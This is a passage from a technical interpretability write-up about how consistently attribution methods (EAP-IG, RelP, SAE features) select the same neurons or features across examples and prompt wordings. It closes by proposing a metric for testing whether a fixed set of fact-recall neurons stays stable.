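A reuse of 4 percent means that an average example shares only one in 25 of its selected units with the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set each task's circuit to zero and compared the damage to that task with the average damage from removing other tasks' circuits. They did this with RelP and with EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients:

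| Units | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Nearly the same whole components appeared for every example, but also for every task. Neurons were much more specific to a task, but few recurred across its examples. Removing the few that did recur usually did far more damage than removing the same number of random neurons. The recurrence isn't due to chance, because if each example's neurons were a random 10 percent of the model, almost none would appear in half of 1,000 examples.

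The 4 percent may not apply directly to knowledge neurons. Each example's set contains ten percent of the model's neurons, or at least 22,000, so it includes many with small and perhaps noisy attributions. A set for one fact contains only a few top-ranked neurons, which may be more stable. The examples of a task also have different answers, and a neuron that promotes one answer would not be expected to appear in half of the sets. Reuse across sums with different answers could therefore be low even if the neurons for each answer were perfectly stable.

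The science questions don't fill this gap. Li and Subramani compared each question with a version that differed only in the order of the options. Neurons that help recall the scientific fact may activate similarly on both versions and so receive little attribution. The method mainly finds neurons that help choose the correct letter.

Chen, Cao and colleagues ran the more direct test by comparing different wordings of the same fact, and they also found very little recurrence in LLaMA3-8B. Both results make it doubtful that the neurons chosen on a few prompts will be the ones that matter on the next prompt.

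The choice of attribution method adds to the uncertainty. The neuron circuits found with EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.16 (the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of the circuits). Two sets of 26 neurons with this overlap would share about seven. If two reasonable methods give such different neurons for Dublin, the researcher should check that both sets give the same result.

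Li and Subramani didn't test transcoders, but they ran a preliminary test of SAE features on Gemma-2-2B, and the features didn't solve the problem. Reuse averaged 17.3 percent for features and 9.4 percent for neurons, but most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41 percent for features and 4 percent for neurons. Specificity was almost the same, with gaps of 28.3 percent of the original accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits. Li and Subramani kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place when they removed features, so that error doesn't explain the result.

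In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, the model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, and has to name the recipient. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each example's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

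Selecting neurons that recur across wordings could similarly keep neurons that respond to the form of the question and discard those that produce "Dublin" under a particular wording. The score could then fall on a new wording even if recall were unchanged. Yavuz also raised this risk in the two-hop study.

A researcher can check for this by computing attributions again on each new prompt. If $A_j(x)$ is neuron $j$'s attribution for "Dublin" on prompt $x$, the share of the positive contributions that comes from the fixed set $K$ is

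$$Q_K(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in K} \max(0, A_j(x))}{\sum_{j} \max(0, A_j(x))}$$

Suppose the set provides 40 percent of the positive contributions on a direct question and 10 percent on a two-hop question, while the total stays the same. A lower neuron-set score on the two-hop question would then probably mean that other neurons contributed more, and would not show that the model recalled the fact less strongly. If the set's share, $Q_K$, stays at 40 percent, this explanation becomes less likely. The researcher still needs control prompts to detect guessing and copying.
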